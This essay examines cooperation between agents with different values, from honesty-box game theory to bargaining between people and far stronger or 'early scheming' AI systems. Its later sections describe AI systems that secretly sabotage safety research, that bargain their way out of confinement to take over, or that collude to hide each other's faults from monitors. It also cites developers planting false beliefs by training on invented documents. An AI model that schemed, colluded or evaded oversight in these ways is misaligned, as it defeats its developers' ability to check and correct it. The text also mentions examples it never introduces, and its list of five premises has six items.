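People who want different things often cooperate. In some small towns, a farmer can leave eggs by the road with a box for the money, and passers-by pay. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used this example in a discussion with Wei Dai, who proposed an approach to rational choice called updateless decision theory. Their subject was groups of agents with nobody in charge.

Dai thought that such a group would coordinate much more easily if its members had the same values, because they would then have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo replied that people can share values without trusting each other, and gave the example of a dictatorship whose citizens all hate the dictator but still fail to act together. Dai objected that these citizens don't share values in his sense, since each would prefer that somebody else took the risk. He meant agents that rank every possible state of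 the world in the same order. Ngo answered that even those agents could get stuck if they weren't sure of each other's values. The relief organisations show that he is right, although their problem would disappear if they could prove to each other what they valued.

They also disagreed about why people pay for the eggs. Ngo attributed it to shared procedural values, which are rules about how to act, such as honesty, that people can share even when their goals differ. Dai thought ordinary game theory was enough to explain it, because a thief has a small chance of being seen and, in a small town, would then lose far more in reputation than the eggs are worth. If the eggs cost £3 and the chance of being seen is 1%, paying is the better choice when a bad reputation would cost the thief more than £300.

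*Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) illustrates the difference with two games. In both, the first player can hold back, which leaves each player with 0, or send something to the second. If the second player makes a fair return, both get 2. If she keeps everything, the first player loses 1, while she gets 5 in the Trust Game but loses 1 in the Market Game. A bakery customer faces the Market Game's payoffs, because if she runs out without paying, she may be caught, and the baker will probably refuse to serve her again. Dai in effect treats the honesty box as a Market Game, while Ngo thinks people would behave well in some Trust Games too.

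The two accounts lead to different predictions about what a passer-by would do if everyone else had left town. Dai accepted that people might still pay, because they can't work out their best choice every time and so rely on stored rules. He doubted that such rules would matter much when the stakes were large. Ngo replied that groups instil these rules in their members, much as training instils habits in an AI system, and that people don't derive them from self-interest. He thought game theory was a poor tool for studying groups because it derives each agent's strategy from its final goals.

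Sugden gives a related reason to doubt that preferences over outcomes explain trust. In one well-known economic model, people like to repay kindness, and an act is kind only if it leaves the person doing it worse off. If the first player is certain of a fair return, sending benefits him too, so it isn't kind. The second player then has no kindness to repay and keeps everything. Sugden proposes instead that people can intend to play their part in a practice that benefits everyone in it, without sharing a measure of what is good.

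Predictive trust can rest on either shared values or reputation, as long as the resulting forecast is right. Ngo noted that shared values can undermine cooperation, as in honour cultures that treat some kinds of cooperativeness as weakness. Reputation can fail abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. In experiments with the model, the set of players who could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to nobody as conditions gradually worsened.

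Theories like Dai's were partly meant to explain how very capable agents could coordinate without shared values, but he thought that years of work had not produced a good explanation. The results on programs that read each other's code show that such agents can have cooperative equilibria, but not how they would agree on one.

### The argument in five premises

The case for trust without shared values can be set out as follows:

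1. Some outcome is better for both agents than what they would get without cooperating.
2. Each agent predicts the other's policy well enough.
3. Each agent's policy is conditional, so that it cooperates only if it expects the other to cooperate.
4. Each agent gains by staying predictable.
5. Neither agent can get more by acting alone.
6. So the agents can cooperate, and neither has a reason to stop, even if they want different things.

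The first premise fails in Matching Pennies, where no outcome is better for both players than another. It fails less often in real disputes, because people usually lose something by fighting. Suppose two heirs each have an even chance of winning a lawsuit over a house worth 100, and each would spend 10 on lawyers. Going to court is worth 40 to each on average, while tossing a coin for the house is worth 50. The political scientist James Fearon argued similarly that disputes over things that can't be divided are rarely enough on their own to cause war.

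Without the second premise, even an honest trustee can lose a deal, as in the Trust Game when the truster is only 80% sure that the trustee is honest.

The third premise excludes agents that cooperate whatever happens. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, gives the example of playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock is perfectly predictable, so an agent that wants only its own payoff should defect. Conditional policies aren't sufficient either. Two conditional cooperators may both defect, so the argument shows that cooperation can last but not that it will begin.

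Arms inspections can violate the fourth premise. Two countries may both intend to keep a treaty and want each other to know it. But the inspections that would prove this might also reveal where a country keeps its remaining missiles, which would help the other destroy them in a surprise attack. If the danger is large enough, both countries refuse inspections and the treaty fails.

### When one agent is much stronger

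The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy if one agent is much more powerful than the other. Suppose two agents dispute resources worth 100. The stronger would win a fight with probability *w*, and each would lose *k* in the fight, whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 100*w* − *k* on average to the stronger agent and 100(1 − *w*) − *k* to the weaker. Both do at least as well as they would by fighting if they agree on a division that gives the weaker agent between 100(1 − *w*) − *k* and 100(1 − *w*) + *k*.

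| Stronger agent's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to each | What the weaker agent could get by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0 to 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 |

As long as fighting causes any loss, some agreement is better for both agents than a fight. But the most the weaker agent can get from an agreement falls towards nothing as the other agent becomes stronger and fighting causes less loss. The weaker agent must also worry that the stronger one will demand more later, particularly if the agreement itself shifts the balance of power.

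One remedy is for the agents to take turns giving up options, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament. Each step has to be verifiable, and small enough that neither agent gains by stopping there. Disarmament doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and determining whether it can is NP-hard in general.

Soares applies the problem of unequal power to an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is far more capable than people. Some people hope that such an AI would leave humanity a share of the universe, because certain decision theories recommend cooperating with agents that can predict you. Soares argues that these theories recommend cooperation only when it gets the agent more of what it wants, and an AI that can take everything gets more paperclips by taking it than by sharing.

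Soares adds that people probably couldn't make their choice depend on what the AI was going to do. Suppose they hold the AI in a secure computer, and it promises them half the universe if they release it. They think there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, so they expect a quarter of the universe on average and let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and it would get the whole universe instead of half. To avoid this, people would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. Soares suspects that anyone who could do that could build an AI that helped them without a bargain.

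One reply relies on the AI's uncertainty about its situation. Matolcsi (2024) defends the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If people keep control of their AI in some possible worlds, they could later simulate many AIs that have apparently taken over, and reward those that spare humanity. A real AI that couldn't tell itself from the simulated ones would have to take the possible reward into account. The trust threshold for this might be very low. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of the AI's resources and the reward is worth a thousandth of them, the AI should spare humanity if it thinks the reward has more than about a one-in-a-million chance.

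Soares replies that a very capable AI could tell it was in the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation. He adds that the rewards must come out of whatever people control. An AI that gives up half the universe in return for simulated rewards worth 1% of the universe ends up with 51% instead of 100%. This objection is weaker when the AI is asked to give up only a small share. Even for a single star system, though, Soares expects the AI could become confident enough that the people it faced had not made their choice depend on its own. The simulation reply also works only if people keep control fairly often in situations that look alike to the AI, since otherwise nobody would be there to provide the rewards.

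Another reply is that the stronger agent may gain from trade, even with a partner that is worse at everything. Suppose the stronger agent can make 10 tools or 10 meals in an hour, and the weaker one can make 1 tool or 5 meals. If the weaker agent trades its meals for half a tool per meal, both do better than they would alone. But this compares trade only with leaving the weaker agent alone. The stronger agent might do better by taking the land and energy the weaker one uses, if it could produce more with them. Trade protects the weaker agent only if that agent has something that force would destroy, such as knowledge or willing cooperation.

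Repeated dealings have a similar limit. If trade brings the stronger agent 4 a year and has a 95% chance of continuing after each year, it is worth 4/0.05 = 80, so the agent would rather seize its partner's resources if they are worth 100. With a 97% chance of continuing, trade is worth 133 and the agent keeps trading. But if it learns to do the partner's work itself, the yearly gain from trade falls towards 0, and seizing the resources is then the better choice however likely trade is to continue.

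A strong agent might still treat a weak one well because others are watching. Suppose a share *r* of the agents it expects to meet are "rocks", which always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate with the rocks. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with everyone earns 3 per encounter. Exploiting the rocks earns 5 from each rock and 1 from each other agent, an average of 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r*, which is less than 3 if *r* is below 1/2. Soares accepts this reasoning but doubts that enough powerful agents would punish the exploitation of weak ones. Nobody has evidence about how such agents would behave.

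### Deals with AI systems that are not yet strong

An AI system that couldn't succeed by acting alone still satisfies the fifth premise, so some researchers propose bargaining with such systems early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer would ask such a system to reveal that it has different goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

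The system's main alternative to a deal with people is to help a more capable successor take over and hope for a share. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward the traitor. The successor may have different goals, and the system can't negotiate with it before it exists, whereas people can make an offer now. They can also offer less if the system wants something modest, or if extra resources matter less to it once it has some.

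The developer has to predict whether the system will do what it agreed to. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains that the difficulty of this prediction depends on what the developer is buying.

| What the developer buys | When the developer can check it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the system's goals differ | Often at once |
| Useful work | At once for some tasks, only later for others |
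| A promise not to seize control | Usually only later |

A system might also accept a deal in one conversation and ignore it in the next, or claim to have hidden goals because its training data described such deals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes that it is hard to discuss these deals without treating the system as a person. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* uses a less demanding standard, by which a deal of some kind is possible if the system behaves better when offered one and its behaviour depends on whether the developer follows through.

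Doubt on either side makes a deal more expensive. Let *A* be the value of the system's best alternative and *V* the value of its help to the developer. If the system thinks the developer will pay with probability *q*, it needs an offer of at least *A*/*q*. If the developer thinks the system will comply with probability *r*, and has to pay either way, it will offer at most *rV*. A deal is possible only if

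*qr* > *A*/*V*.

If the help is worth ten times the alternative, *qr* must be above 0.1. Two parties that each give the other a 30% chance of keeping its word can't make a deal, because 0.3 × 0.3 is only 0.09. The developer can't always solve this by offering more, because an implausibly high offer may be harder to believe, as Redwood Research warns.

A developer's promise is hard for an AI system to believe, mainly because the developer controls so much of what the system sees and learns. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes this as a very vulnerable position for the AI. Developers routinely lie to AI systems in tests, according to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, and they can also give a system false beliefs by training it on invented documents. A system that has learned to recognise tests may therefore mistake a genuine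 offer for another test. Making tests indistinguishable from real use makes them more informative, but it also makes genuine offers harder to recognise.

Even a system that believes the offer is real may doubt that it will ever benefit. It has no legal personality, so it can't own the money or sue for it. The company's leaders may change, or a government may cancel the arrangement. Negotiating is also risky, because the developer may learn that the system's goals are different from its own and retrain it, while the system by default forgets the conversation.

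The proposals try to reduce these doubts in several ways:

- The developer could publish a policy on when it will be honest with AI systems, an idea that Forethought credits to Lukas Finnveden. It could also reserve a special marker, which only it can produce, for messages in which it promises not to lie.
- Independent trustees could hold the money, so that the system has to trust them more than the company.
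- The developer could make payments that take effect immediately and can't be reversed, and build up a record of keeping small promises.
- It could tell every system to negotiate as if its goals were different, even if they weren't. Taking part in the negotiation would then reveal nothing.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours immediate payments over long-term promises, partly because a company lacks the authority to bind future governments or generations. It also suggests limiting some research on implanting false beliefs, so that an AI could have reason to trust at least one source of information. The drawback is that evaluators may need the same methods to run realistic tests.

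The period in which deals are useful could also be short. If capabilities advance quickly, AI systems may go from being easy to control to being strong enough to refuse any offer, with little time in between. Redwood Research says its proposal still needs legal groundwork and experiments, so its confidence that developers can make credible promises is based more on argument than on practice.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

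All five premises concern only the two cooperating agents. Their agreement can still harm others, as when the oligarchs in Simpson's example fix prices. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that pricing algorithms could collude similarly as more firms use AI to set prices.

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs either shop £1 to supply. Each shop charges either £2 or £1.60. The 100 customers all buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

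| | Profits of the two shops | Total paid by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £2 | £50 and £50 | £200 |
| One charges £2, the other £1.60 | £0 and £60 | £160 |
| Both charge £1.60 | £30 and £30 | £160 |

The shops are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. If each program charges £2 until the other undercuts it and £1.60 from then on, the patience threshold is (60 − 50)/(60 − 30), or 1/3. Programs that check each other's prices every hour would easily meet it, and the owners would never need to discuss prices. Together the shops earn £40 more than they would by competing, all of it from their customers.

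A regulator could prevent this only by making one of the premises false. If each program learned of a price cut only after ten rounds, the cheating shop would earn £60 in each of those rounds, and the patience threshold would rise from 0.33 to about 0.90. But this delay would be hard to impose, because customers need to see prices and a rival's program can usually read whatever customers can.

Some methods for making AI safe depend on competition between AI systems, for example by having one system look for faults in another's work. The developer then doesn't want the two systems to cooperate. If they can predict each other well and both gain by concealing faults, the developer is in the same position as the shops' customers.
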